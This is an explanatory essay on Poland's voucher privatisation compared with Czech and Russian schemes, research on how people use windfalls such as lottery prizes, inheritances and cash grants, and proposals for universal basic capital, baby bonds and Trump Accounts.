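Poland's reformers devised their scheme in 1991, but politicians argued for years about which firms to include and how much power to give foreign managers. Parliament passed the law in April 1993, and sales to the public began only in November 1995. Błaszczyk, Górzyński and colleagues describe the scheme in *Secondary Privatization in Poland (Part II)*. The state placed 512 firms with 15 National Investment Funds and hired professional managers, many of them foreign, to improve the firms and then sell them. One fund took the lead in each firm with 33% of the shares,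 and the other 14 divided 27% between them. Employees received 15% free, and the state kept 25%.

Each adult Pole could buy a certificate for 20 zł and later exchange it for one share in each of the 15 funds. Unlike Russians and Czechs, Poles did not have to judge firms or choose a fund. About 26 million people, or 95% of those entitled, bought certificates, according to RFE/RL (1997). Holders could sell their certificates from the first day.

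By December 1996 more than half had done so or given them away. The polling organisation CBOS, in *Świadectwa udziałowe* (January 1997), questioned 1,115 adults. Of those who had collected a certificate, 47% still had it. The rest had mostly sold to strangers, banks or currency exchange offices, and 8% had given theirs to relatives or friends. CBOS asked everyone who had parted with a certificate for the main reason:

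| Monthly income per family member | Still held the certificate | Parted with it because they needed money |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 zł | 23% | 67% |
| 151 to 225 zł | 34% | 62% |
| 226 to 325 zł | 47% | 62% |
| 326 to 425 zł | 47% | 49% |
| Over 426 zł | 67% | 34% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the people who had parted with their certificates. Across all incomes, 57% had needed money, 16% thought they would gain nothing by waiting, and only 6% had not known what else to do with the certificate.

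This is better evidence about liquidity constraints than the Russian polls, because everybody held the same asset under the same law and CBOS recorded how poor they were. Education may also explain the pattern, since richer people tended to have more of it. About 81% of graduates had kept their certificates, compared with 33% of people with only primary schooling. But the reasons people gave match their incomes, and the unemployed were among the least likely to have kept their certificates, at 26%.

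Many people knew little about the certificates, though sellers rarely gave this as their reason for selling. CBOS's July 1997 report of the same title found that only 24% knew what they would get in May 1997, when people could begin exchanging certificates for shares. By then 35% of adults still had a certificate, and almost half of them had not thought about what to do with it.

### What the certificates proved to be worth

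Błaszczyk and colleagues give the combined price of one share in each fund, which is what a holder got for a certificate:

| Date | Value of one certificate's shares |
|---|---|
| End of 1997 | 122.55 zł |
| End of 1998 | 65.65 zł |
| End of 1999 | 59.77 zł |
| End of 2000 | 53.78 zł |

People in the December 1996 survey who had bought extra certificates had paid an average of 58 zł per certificate. This average is rough because it comes from a few dozen buyers, some of whom had bought from relatives at the original price. Before allowing for inflation, a poor family that sold at about that price in 1996 did no worse than one that held on until the end of 2000. Only people who waited and sold in 1997 did much better. All three groups got back more than the 20 zł they had paid.

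The firms that managed the funds received a fixed fee, initially $2.5 million to $3 million a year per fund, plus a small bonus tied to the share price. From 1997 to 2000, their pay came to as much as half of the market value of the funds' assets. Large investors, mainly banks and insurers, bought stakes of 30 to 40%, enough to control a fund's board and award the management contract to their own firm. If a fund paid 10 million zł to a firm owned by an investor with a 30% stake, that investor would lose 3 million as a shareholder and receive 10 million as a manager.

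The American-style fund group Everest Capital managed three of the funds. In 1999 these funds' losses equalled 65%, 50% and 40% of their own capital. The Polish treasury objected and, with the help of the state-controlled insurer PZU, regained control of two of the three by buying shares on the market. The state had set aside 85% of the funds for citizens, but by the start of 2001 small investors' portion had fallen to 41%. The weekly Polityka wrote that the funds, meant as a school for new owners, had ended up with large financial institutions.

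### Comparing the three countries

| | Czech Republic | Poland | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Below 10% a year by the mid-1990s | Higher than in the Czech Republic | 1,500% in 1992 |
| Jobs and pay | Unemployment below 4% | High unemployment from 1990 | Months of unpaid wages |
| Household savings | Most people had some | Most sellers needed cash | Inflation had destroyed them |
| Sale for cash before exchange | Forbidden | Allowed from the first day | Allowed from the first day |
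| Who recorded share ownership | A central register | A national depository | Often the firm's own managers |
| Main way small holders lost value | Tunnelling | Management fees | Cheap sales and dilution |
| Parted with the asset | 19% had sold all their shares and 28% some by January 1996 | 53% had sold or given away their certificate by December 1996 | 30% had sold their voucher and 12% had given it away by June 1994 |

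Poles sold their certificates at least as often as Russians sold their vouchers, even though hardship was more widespread in Russia. The figures are not strictly comparable, because many Russians who exchanged their vouchers for shares later sold the shares. But they suggest that needy people sell their assets even in a fairly stable economy if there is a buyer nearby.

Fewer Czechs than Poles were short of money, and Czechs could not legally sell until they received their shares, mostly in 1993 or later. Their windfall was also larger, at about six weeks' average pay, while the Polish windfall of 58 zł was around a fifth of one month's income per person in a middle-income family. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show how much each difference mattered. The comparison between rich and poor Poles is cleaner, and it suggests that people sold because they needed money.

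### Institutions, the European Union and the method

Guriev and Rachinsky argue that a country's method of privatisation made little difference in the end. They put more weight on its institutions, such as courts and regulators, and on whether it could expect to join the European Union. In Central and Eastern Europe the prospect of membership convinced people that reform would last. In the former Soviet Union owners went on fearing that the state would take their property back. Their figures for financial wealth per person in 2005, set beside the main privatisation methods that Nellis lists, allow a rough test:

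| Country | Main method for large firms | Financial wealth per person |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Vouchers | $7,564 |
| Hungary | Direct sales | $6,222 |
| Poland | Direct sales | $4,493 |
| Slovakia | Direct sales | $4,236 |
| Bulgaria | Direct sales | $1,381 |
| Russia | Vouchers | $1,136 |
| Romania | Sales to managers and workers | $818 |

The Czech Republic and Russia both relied on vouchers, yet Czechs ended up with nearly seven times as much financial wealth as Russians. Hungary sold its firms directly, and Hungarians ended up with a similar amount to Czechs. Both comparisons support Guriev and Rachinsky. Bulgaria and Romania weaken their argument about the EU, because both countries were about to join and their people had roughly as little as Russians. Richer countries also hold more financial wealth whatever their institutions. The figures include bank deposits and leave out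 much of what wealthy Russians keep abroad, so they are weak evidence of what became of the vouchers.

Slovakia is a closer comparison, because Slovaks took part in the same first wave as Czechs, under the same rules. The method worked just as well there, but after the split Vladimír Mečiar's government cancelled the second wave for political reasons. It sold firms cheaply, on long credit, mostly to its political allies. Slovaks who had registered for the second wave received bonds with a face value of 10,000 crowns instead of shares.

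Guriev and Rachinsky's argument is stronger for whole countries than for the people who received vouchers. The prospect of EU membership did not prevent tunnelling in the Czech Republic or excessive fees in Poland, and better rules came after the small holders had lost their money. The details of the method also mattered to those holders. Czechs could not sell their points at a kiosk, and Czech managers did not keep the share register, so they could not refuse to record a sale as many Russian managers did.

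Nellis gives the method more weight. Between 1989 and 1998, output per worker rose 6% in the Czech Republic, 29% in Poland and 36% in Hungary, and he blames vouchers for part of the difference. Czech firms that the state sold directly, often to foreign companies, grew faster and hired more people, though he concedes these were probably the better firms to begin with. He still thinks Czechs and Russians were better off than if their governments had delayed privatisation.

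Poland postponed much of its privatisation. By the end of 1996 it had finished privatising only 22% of its 8,441 state enterprises, yet by late 1999 its economy was a quarter larger than in 1989. Nellis attributes this growth to early free trade, strict limits on subsidies, many new private businesses and workers' councils that monitored managers. Most Poles would have felt the growth through jobs and pay, which mattered far more to a family than a certificate worth 54 zł.

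## What lottery winners, heirs and grant recipients do with windfalls

The voucher schemes reached almost every adult at the same time, so nobody can say how Russian, Czech or Polish families would have fared without them. To measure what a windfall does, researchers need to compare people who received one with similar people who did not. They can do this with lotteries, with grant programmes that pick recipients at random, and with inheritances, because the year in which a parent dies is partly chance.

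### Why chance makes good evidence

People who come into money usually differ from people who don't. A shopkeeper who sells a thriving business may be more careful than a neighbour whose shop failed, so comparing their savings ten years later would not reliably show what the money did. Chance decides who wins a lottery, so if 1,000 people buy one ticket each and ten win, the winners and losers should be much alike in age, income and thrift. Any large difference between them later probably comes from the prize. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, adds that the money has to go to individuals rather than the whole economy, because a payment to everybody also changes prices.

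Lottery winners are still not a random sample of the population, because people who buy more tickets win more often and people who don't play are left out. Researchers deal with differences in ticket buying by comparing people who staked the same amount, large winners with small ones, or each household with itself before the win. They can do less about the absence of non-players, although more than half of American adults had played the lottery in the previous year, according to 2005 research cited by Vanderbilt University (2009).

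### How fast Norwegians spent their prizes

*MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) followed 23,728 Norwegian households that won exactly one prize between 1994 and 2006, in games from scratch cards to horse races. The prizes ranged from about $1,100 to $150,000 and averaged $9,240, or between four and five months of household income after tax.

Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so banks and brokers report what each household owns to the tax authority every year. This let the researchers work out spending by subtraction:

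spending = income after tax, including any prize − money added to savings

If a household has an income of $24,000, wins $9,000 and ends the year with $4,000 more in the bank, it must have spent $29,000. The researchers also adjusted for changes in share and house prices, which change a household's wealth even if it saves nothing.

On average, households spent about 52 cents of each dollar in the calendar year they won it, about 20 cents the following year and a total of about 90 cents within five years. They put most of the money they did not spend at once into bank deposits, which they then ran down. About 6 cents went into shares, bonds and funds, and about 7 cents into paying off debt. The first-year figure ranges from 35 to 71 cents, depending on how a few extreme cases are handled.

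This is much faster than the permanent income hypothesis predicts. With a return of 5%, a 50-year-old who expects to live another 30 years should spend about 6.5% of a prize each year, or about a third of it in five years. The study may overstate the speed, though, because it largely misses families who put a prize towards a house, which may be the most lasting use for it. Its method works badly in years when a family buys or sells a home, so the researchers left those years out.

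Households that won less than about $2,000 spent all of it within the year, and sometimes more, while those that won over $8,300 spent a little under half. Households with more ready money also spent a smaller share of their winnings. In the first year, a family with savings and investments about $25,000 above the average spent roughly 8 cents less of each dollar won. Owning a more valuable house had no such effect, and neither did education or total wealth once the researchers allowed for age and ready money. This suggests that spending depended more on circumstances than on character, as did the evidence from the Polish certificates. But even winners with plenty of cash spent a great deal, and Fagereng and his co-authors conclude that a shortage of cash cannot explain the whole pattern.

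In the Norwegian data, people over 63 spent about 15 cents less of each dollar in the first year than people under 39. Older people in the Czech survey had spent more of their windfall than younger ones, but the Norwegian evidence is stronger because it comes from tax records rather than memory. Younger people may spend more because they often expect to earn more later and cannot borrow against those earnings, and older people may spend less because they want to leave something to their children.

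Results differ between lotteries. Dutch households that won €12,500 hardly changed their spending, according to an earlier study that the Norwegian team cites. Some ten years after winning large prizes that were paid out gradually, about 500 people in Massachusetts had saved only 16 cents of each dollar received, Fortune (2022) reports.

### Florida winners and bankruptcy

Florida court records make it hard to believe a finding, repeated in the same Fortune article, that one in three lottery winners eventually goes bankrupt. Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2011), in *The Ticket to Easy Street?*, matched people who won the Fantasy 5 lottery game between 1993 and 2002 with later bankruptcy filings. Of almost 35,000 winners, almost 2,000, or nearly 6%, filed within five years, according to Innovations Report's *Research Looks at Financial Consequences of Winning the Lottery*. At that rate, it would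 take about 29 years for a third of them to file.

*Lottery Winners Do Not Avoid Bankruptcy* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that winning $50,000 to $150,000 delayed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Just after their win, these winners filed less often than people who had won small amounts, but a few years later they filed more often, so over five years the two groups went bankrupt at about the same rate.

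This is evidence against the idea that people mostly go bankrupt through bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job. If they did, $100,000 should have protected many of them for good. In an earlier draft, Hankins and colleagues suggest that a large sum might not help people who care much more about the present than the future, or who get used to an expensive way of life and keep it up after the prize money is gone.

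Fewer than one in ten winners went bankrupt, so the bankruptcy finding is mainly about a minority in financial trouble. It also misses winners who spent everything but stayed solvent, such as someone who goes through $100,000 in three years and then lives on a salary as before.

### Prizes as a way to buy time off

Winners can also use a prize to work less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues find that Swedish lottery winners' earnings fall modestly at once and stay lower for years. The fall is similar for men and women and across education levels. A preliminary version, which used data on about 2.5 million lottery players, found that it lasted more than ten years. The team estimates that winning at 20 reduces lifetime earnings by 17% of the prize, or $17,000 for a prize of $100,000, while winning at 60 reduces them by 4%.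 Winners cut back more than their spouses did, although the household shares the money.

Americans seem to respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) estimates that each extra dollar of income from outside work lowers a household's earnings by about 50 cents in the same period. If a prize gave a family an extra $10,000 a year, the family would earn about $5,000 less, pay $1,000 less tax on its wages and spend $6,000 more. Higher-income households cut their earnings more.

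One set of figures measures how a prize affects lifetime pay and the other measures how a year's extra income affects that year's pay, so the gap between the countries is smaller than it looks. Most people in both countries kept working. A winner who cuts her hours is also counting on being able to increase them later.

### Why Swedish heirs kept or lost their inheritances

Few people win a large lottery prize, but many inherit something. Nekoei and Seim (2021), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, studied 1.46 million Swedes who lost a parent. They compared people whose parent died between 2000 and 2004 with people of the same age and education whose parent died between 2008 and 2012. The second group had not yet inherited when the first group did, so its outcomes before the later deaths show how the first group would have fared without inheriting.

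The average inheritance was about 58,000 kronor ($6,700), a little under a third of a year's pay. After seven years the heirs had used up half of it, and they were on course to use up the rest within about a decade. They used roughly 70% of the money they withdrew to buy goods and services and the other 30% to make up for lower earnings, though up to a third of that fall in earnings may reflect grief or time spent caring for a dying parent. If the heirs had invested the inheritance in the same mix of assets they already owned and left it alone, it would have doubled.

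Nekoei and Seim find that heirs in the top 5% by wealth or by size of inheritance kept their inheritances almost intact. Every group used its inheritance to increase its yearly resources by about 13 to 16% of the inheritance's value, so the data do not support the explanation that rich people are thriftier. Rich heirs could cover this increase from returns, while everyone else took about half of it from the inheritance itself.

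The arithmetic is easy to follow with an inheritance of 100,000 kronor from which the heir takes 14,000 at the end of each year:

| Yearly return | Left after seven years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10,800 |
| 7% | 39,400 |
| 10% | 62,100 |
| 14% | 100,000 |

Most of the difference in returns came from where people kept the money. Wealthy heirs held more of it in shares, funds and property, while other heirs held more in bank accounts. Wealthy heirs also earned more on the same kinds of asset and paid less interest on their debts. These were good years for Swedish investors, and a doubling in seven years implies a return of about 10% a year. In a long slump, the wealthy heirs would presumably have used up some of their inheritances too.

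Inheritances therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor for a while and then widen it. The richest 1% of heirs owned 30% of all heirs' wealth before inheriting. They received only 6% of the inheritances, so their share of wealth fell by 1.65 percentage points when they inherited. Within a decade the effect had reversed. *Inheritance and wealth inequality*, another study of Swedish registers, finds that inheritances lower the Gini coefficient for wealth by 5 to 10%, and that what heirs do afterwards weakens this effect.

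Equal gifts to everyone would probably follow a similar course if people invested them as differently as Swedish heirs did. The Swedish evidence directly supports Trammell and Patel's claim that unequal returns widen gaps in wealth, at least among people who inherit.

### Georgia's land lottery of 1832

The American state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, which makes it possible to follow winners for decades. The land in the 1832 lottery belonged to the Cherokee, whom the authorities later expelled in the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. Every white man aged 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years could enter once, and men with a wife or young children could enter twice. About 98% of eligible men took part. Officials put about 85,000 names in one drum and the same number of slips in another. Of those slips, 18,309 each described a plot of 160 acres and the rest were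 blank. Officials drew from both drums together, so each entry had a little over a one in five chance of winning.

A winner paid an $18 fee and could sell his claim immediately without seeing the land. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, put the value of a winning slip close to the median wealth of the time. They also estimate that the average winner was later about $750 better off than non-winners, which was five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. Very few modern windfalls are that large.

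*Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) uses the 1850 census to compare men on the published list of winners with other men who had been eligible. Eighteen years after the draw, winners were on average about $700 richer than losers. But the poorest third of winners were no richer than the poorest third of losers. Nearly all of the gain went to the upper half, so wealth was more unequal among winners than among losers.

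This result surprised economists who believed in poverty traps, in which a poor man has a good use for money but too little to begin. For example, he might need $500 for a plough, animals and a year's food before a farm could support him, and nobody will lend it to him. A plot worth $700 should have let him start farming, and the poorest men should have gained most. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that many of them lacked something else that helps people hold on to wealth, such as patience, farming skill or caution about bad risks, but they cannot tell which mattered. Failure to claim the land does not explain the result, because men at every level of wealth in 1850 had claimed theirs at similar rates.

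Three limits of the study make this reading less certain. The census counted only land, buildings and enslaved people as wealth, so a man who had turned his prize into cash or tools would look poor. The researchers matched men by name and counted any winner they missed as a loser, which makes the measured gain too small. They also compared the poorest winners with the poorest losers as groups, so winning may have made some men poor and kept others from poverty without the comparison showing it.

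The prize did even less for the next generation. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no wealthier than losers' sons in 1860 or 1870 and had no better occupations in 1880. Their grandchildren were no more likely to be able to read or to go to school. If each winner had divided his extra wealth among his children, a son should have been about $140 richer in 1870, a gain the data rule out under reasonable assumptions. Wealthy fathers in Georgia usually had better-educated sons, but that link probably came from something other than money.

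### Cash grants that start a business

The poorest people today have made better use of small windfalls. Bleakley and Ferrie mention an experiment in Sri Lanka in which self-employed people received grants worth about a month's unskilled pay, and their profits rose substantially over the following years.

A programme in Uganda gave thousands of young people $400 each in 2008 to help them start a skilled trade. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez found that after four years, recipients worked 17% more and earned 38% more than similar people who had received nothing. *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* reports that by the ninth year, the two groups had the same levels of employment, earnings and spending.

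The recipients' investment levelled off, and people without grants caught up by starting businesses or finding casual work, but the recipients had not lost their money. They still owned more durable goods and were more likely to work in a skilled trade, according to the World Bank's *Uganda* (2019). For someone who would otherwise earn a dollar a day, a 38% rise is worth about $140 a year, so three such years would repay the $400 grant. Several better years are a good return on that sum, even though the grant did not change the recipients' position for life.

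In Kenya, the timing of payments affected how poor families used cash. Haushofer and Shapiro (2016), in *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor*, worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. The charity randomly assigned rural families to receive either a lump sum or monthly instalments. Monthly payments improved food security more, and lump sums were more likely to go on durable goods. The researchers take this as a sign that families had trouble saving and borrowing. A family that receives $40 a month can eat better straight away but may never save enough for a metal roof.

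A later GiveDirectly trial compared whole villages. Some adults received about $500 at once, others about $22.50 a month for two years, and others the same monthly amount with a promise that it would continue for twelve years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after about two years, the lump sum had done more to create businesses than the two-year monthly payments. The twelve-year promise also worked well. Many of those recipients turned their monthly income into lump sums by joining savings clubs, in which everybody pays in each month and members take turns receiving the pot.

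People with a profitable use for capital therefore gained from receiving it as a lump sum. In the Ugandan and Kenyan cases, recipients usually needed it for tools or stock for a workshop or small shop where they worked themselves. The grant would have been worth less to someone whose work nobody would buy.

### Families that lost a fortune

Evidence about rebuilding lost wealth is much rarer. The best study concerns former slaveholders. In 1860, the legal ownership of enslaved people accounted for about half of all wealth in the American South, and about a fifth of white households owned them. The Civil War ended slavery, and owners received no compensation except in the District of Columbia.

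Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compare slaveholding families with white Southern families who were equally rich in 1860 but held more of their wealth in other forms, such as land or shops. Both groups went through the war, so the difference between them shows the effect of losing slave wealth. Boustan says in the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021) that by 1870 slaveholders had typically lost about 20% more than the comparison families, and the largest slaveholders 50 to 70% more. Slaveholders' sons had almost caught up by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

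Ager and colleagues find little sign that the sons recovered through inherited talent or business skill. Sons recovered in towns, where the comparison families were merchants and manufacturers and presumably just as enterprising. They also recovered in counties that grew little cotton, so experience of running plantations does not explain the recovery. Connections fit the evidence better. The sons tended to marry the daughters of other former slaveholders, from families that had lost less than their own. Historians also describe relatives setting young men up in textile mills and shops. This evidence is indirect, and Ager and colleagues say only that such networks may have helped.

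The measure of recovery is also rough. The 1900 census did not ask about wealth, so the researchers estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. They assigned a son who farmed the typical wealth of farmers in his county, whether he owned 50 acres or 500.

Most former slaveholders also kept their land, because the government had dropped its plans to redistribute it by 1866. They had enough political influence to pass laws that made it harder for freed people to leave an employer, and armed groups terrorised those who resisted. Freed people came out of the war with almost no property and no such allies.

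Recovery also meant catching up with neighbours who had become poorer themselves. By 1870, even Southerners who probably owned no slaves had lost at least half their wealth compared with Northerners who had been equally rich. About a quarter of the Southern loss was still visible among sons in 1900, and about a tenth among grandsons in 1940. A family that loses its money can marry, borrow or work its way back more easily when the economy around it is thriving than when everybody nearby has lost money too, as Russian savers had in 1992.

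Large gains in family wealth did not benefit sons in Georgia, and sons across the South suffered little lasting harm when their families lost large amounts. Both results suggest that nineteenth-century families passed on mostly things other than money, such as contacts, habits and access to good jobs.

### The wages and laws behind these results

All of these people could still earn money. The Norwegian winners spent about $20,800 a year, so an average prize of $9,240 would have supported them for just over five months. They could spend 90% of it in five years without much risk, since their pay or pension continued. The Ugandans who received no grant caught up through business and casual labour, and the sons of slaveholders did so through jobs in trade and industry. If machines did nearly all the work, people could not recover in any of these ways, and those who lost a windfall might well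 never make up the loss.

People might spend a windfall differently if they knew they would never earn again. Norwegian lottery winners over 63, who were at or near the end of their working lives, spent less of their prizes in the first year than younger winners did. But the households with the least cash spent fastest, and a family without wages would soon be short of cash. Nobody has observed a large group of working-age people who received a windfall and had no prospect of earning again, so whether caution or need would affect their spending more is a guess.

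The law also helped Scandinavians keep their windfalls. Norwegian lottery winners put about 42 cents of each dollar in the bank in the year they won, and the money was still there when they wanted it. Russians who put money in the bank at the end of 1991 lost about 94% of its value in a year. Swedish heirs' shares and flats were listed in reliable registers, and company directors could not refuse to record a sale, whereas many Russian managers refused to.

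Georgia's lottery winners also had secure title, but only because the state had overridden the Cherokee's. The Cherokee challenged their eviction in court while settlers were already buying and selling claims to Cherokee land, and the final ruling went against the Cherokee in 1838.

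## Giving people capital of their own

The lottery winners, heirs and grant recipients who spent all their money could mostly fall back on wages. A government that gave out property to replace wages would have to consider how people would get it and keep it. Trammell and Ho use the term universal basic capital for schemes in which the state gives every citizen capital assets, such as a stake in an index fund or shares in AI companies, so that people can live off the dividends. The state may also limit how much of these assets people can sell.

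### Why owning might be safer than a yearly payment

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. It gives people no assets, and a legislature can reduce it in any budget. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares, and the companies pay them dividends directly. To take that income away, a government would have to tax the dividends or seize the shares, which is harder than reducing a payment.

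Britain's Child Trust Fund shows the difference. It gave children born between September 2002 and the start of January 2011 a voucher for at least £250, or £500 if the family was poor, to invest until they turned 18. A new government that wanted to cut its deficit ended the scheme in 2010. Children born later got nothing. Those who already had accounts lost the second payment due at seven, but kept the accounts and everything in them.

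Owning shares can also give citizens income from companies that their government can no longer tax effectively. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion a year and moves its headquarters and data centres abroad. Its home country could lose most of the tax, but if its citizens own 10% of the shares, they are still entitled to 10% of whatever the company pays out. Shareholders can also vote on how a company is run, while people who receive only cash can influence it only through elections and laws. But Trammell and Ho add that a state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of small shareholders.

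Giving people capital costs far more at the start than paying them a yearly income. Paying $2,500 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $850 billion a year. A stake that yields $2,500 a year at 5% is worth $50,000, so giving one to everybody would cost $17 trillion, more than half of what the country produces in a year. Giving a stake only to newborns, of whom there are about 3.6 million a year, would cost $180 billion a year. But it would take a lifetime to reach everybody, and a 45-year-old who lost her job to a machine would get nothing.

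### Whether to give people capital or the money to buy it

Even if owning capital is safer than relying on a basic income, the state need not hand capital out. Trammell and Ho compare giving people capital instead of cash to giving them food stamps instead of cash. People could use a basic income to buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or they could spend it all and rely on the next payment. The liberal case for cash is that people know their own needs better than the government does. For example, a woman with a sick child may be right to prefer $2,500 now to a larger shareholding.

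Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway. One is that people might save too little of their income or invest it badly, because they are used to always being able to go back to work and to trusting the state to look after them. The Norwegian lottery winners' quick spending gives this worry some support, though the winners still had wages or pensions to live on.

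Another reason is that one person's capital may protect other people. If a few owners controlled most of the machines, including armed drones, they could dominate everyone else, so a citizen who sold them her shares would make her neighbours less safe as well as herself. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect even people without guns. This is the hardest argument for a liberal to answer, because the seller's choice also endangers others. But the argument applies mainly to voting shares, and small shareholders today rarely vote.

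The last reason is cost. If only large investors can get into the best private companies, the state may be able to invest for everyone more cheaply than each person could alone. This supports a single state fund more than it supports millions of separate accounts.

Giving people capital is similar to giving them a regular income. If people could freely borrow and lend at 5%, an $80,000 stake and a permanent income of $4,000 a year would be worth the same, and anyone could turn one into the other. In practice they differ because poor people cannot borrow at 5% and governments restrict what people can do with each. Trammell and Ho note that a government could forbid people to borrow against their basic income, as with Social Security. A basic income with that rule would be very similar, for the recipient, to a stake that nobody can sell, except when a government wanted to save money.

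### A stake for young adults and coupons that buy only shares

Attempts to spread ownership through sales and tax breaks have had limited success. The economist Branko Milanovic, in Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025), finds that 77% of households in rich and middle-income countries get practically no cash income from capital, meaning less than about $100 a person a year. Even in Norway, South Korea and China, where capital income is most widespread, about half of households get none. Margaret Thatcher promised Britain a "people's capitalism", but in Milanovic's view this mostly amounted to selling council housing. American schemes that give employees shares in their firms also had little effect, which the economist Isabel Sawhill blamed on weak tax incentives.

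Giving everybody a lump sum is a much older idea. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone £15 at 21, as compensation for the land that private owners had taken out of common use. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott revived the idea in *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), which proposed giving young American citizens $80,000 each (roughly double that in today's money) in four yearly instalments. A 2% yearly tax on large fortunes would pay for it at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay the money with interest when they died.

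People who finished high school could spend the stake on anything, such as college, a house, a business or a long holiday. Ackerman and Alstott accepted that some would waste it, and thought that treating adults as free citizens meant letting them. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs prefers a basic income partly because nobody can waste all of it at 21. A 25-year-old who has spent her stake is no worse off than most 25-year-olds are now if she can still earn wages, but under full automation she would have nothing to live on for the next sixty years.

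The economist John Roemer proposed nearly the opposite in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every adult would receive the same number of coupons, which they could exchange for shares in companies, mainly through investment funds. Shares would have prices in coupons, and nobody could buy or sell them for money. Suppose a citizen gets 1,000 coupons and buys 50 shares at 20 coupons each. If each share pays $3 a year, she receives $150 a year. If the price rises to 40 coupons, she can exchange her shares for 2,000 coupons' worth of shares in other companies, but not for cash. When she dies, her coupons go back to the treasury.

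Roemer expected that without this rule, poor people would soon sell their shares to rich people, as Russians were already doing with their vouchers when his book appeared. He also thought concentrated ownership was bad for everyone else, because someone who owns a tenth of a chemical company gains far more from laxer pollution laws than someone who owns a few shares.

Coupons leave two problems. Elderly holders who cannot sell or bequeath their coupons would prefer companies that run down their equipment and pay out all their money. And if nobody can build up a large stake, shareholders don't have much reason to check on managers. Roemer wanted banks to check on them instead, as banks did in large Japanese business groups. The Czech banks that ran voucher funds could have done the same but did little of it.

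### Accounts that start at birth

Other designs give the money to children and let it grow. In 2010 the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity proposed "baby bonds", trust funds that children could use from the age of 18. Children from the least wealthy families would get the largest funds, worth about $50,000 to $60,000. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley later proposed $1,000 at birth and up to $2,000 a year after that, depending on family income. Their 2023 bill never left committee, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). Connecticut has a smaller scheme, which invests $3,200 for each baby born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by the state's health programme for poor families. Recipients can claim the money between the ages of 18 and 30 for education, a home, a business or retirement.

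The federal government chose a flat payment. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which are retirement accounts for children under 18, with $1,000 from the Treasury for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- Until the year the child turns 18, the money must stay in a fund that tracks a broad index of American shares, with yearly fees of no more than 0.1%.
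- Family and friends can add up to $5,000 a year between them, and employers can contribute within that limit. Charities and local governments can give more, but they have to give the same amount to every child of a certain age or in a certain area, so they can't choose children by need.
- Nobody can withdraw money before the year the child turns 18, except to move it into an account for disabled people.
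- After that, the holder can spend the money on anything, but usually pays income tax and an extra 10% on withdrawals before the age of 59½. The extra 10% does not apply to some uses, such as college or up to $10,000 towards a first home.

According to the IRS, the American tax authority, if the family doesn't pick a fund, the bank or other institution that runs the account picks one. Russians with vouchers had no such default.

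At first, parents had to sign their children up for Trump Accounts. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) reported in June that parents had signed up about 6 million of 73 million children, or 8%, and that experts worried poorer families were falling behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that 86% of participants came from families earning less than $200,000, according to Bramwell's *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* (2026). Most American families earn less than that, so the figure does not show whether poor families joined as often as others.

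On 1 October 2026 the Treasury automatically opened accounts for the 60 million children whose parents had not acted. An earlier experiment suggests that many of them would otherwise have gone without one. In 2007 researchers in Oklahoma automatically opened accounts containing $1,000 for randomly chosen newborns, and nearly all of those children kept them. Among the other babies, whose parents had to open an account themselves, only a few per cent ever had one.

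The new American rule opens accounts automatically, but parents still have to act to get the $1,000 and any contributions from employers, as Almazora (2026) explains in *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*. If they don't, the account has no government money in it. Britain opened Child Trust Funds for children whose parents did nothing, and paid the money in. But in September 2024 about 670,000 young adults had still not claimed theirs, which were worth about £2,200 on average.

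Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion by late November, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). That is about $130 for each of 70 million children. Just over $1 billion came from more than 3 million friends and relatives, who gave an average of about $330 each, and much of the rest came from charitable donors and the Treasury.

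President Trump predicted that the children would be "quite rich" by 18. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, which would bring in $120 a year. A child whose family also adds $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, roughly sixty times as much. The accounts give every child who gets the seed money a little capital, but they shelter far more money from yearly tax for families that can already save. Baby bonds that are larger for children from less wealthy families would avoid this problem, but they would need much more government money.

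### Shares in AI companies

People with index funds already indirectly own part of the listed AI companies. Some politicians and executives want citizens to own a larger part, or to own it directly. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, reported that nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI firms share some of their wealth.

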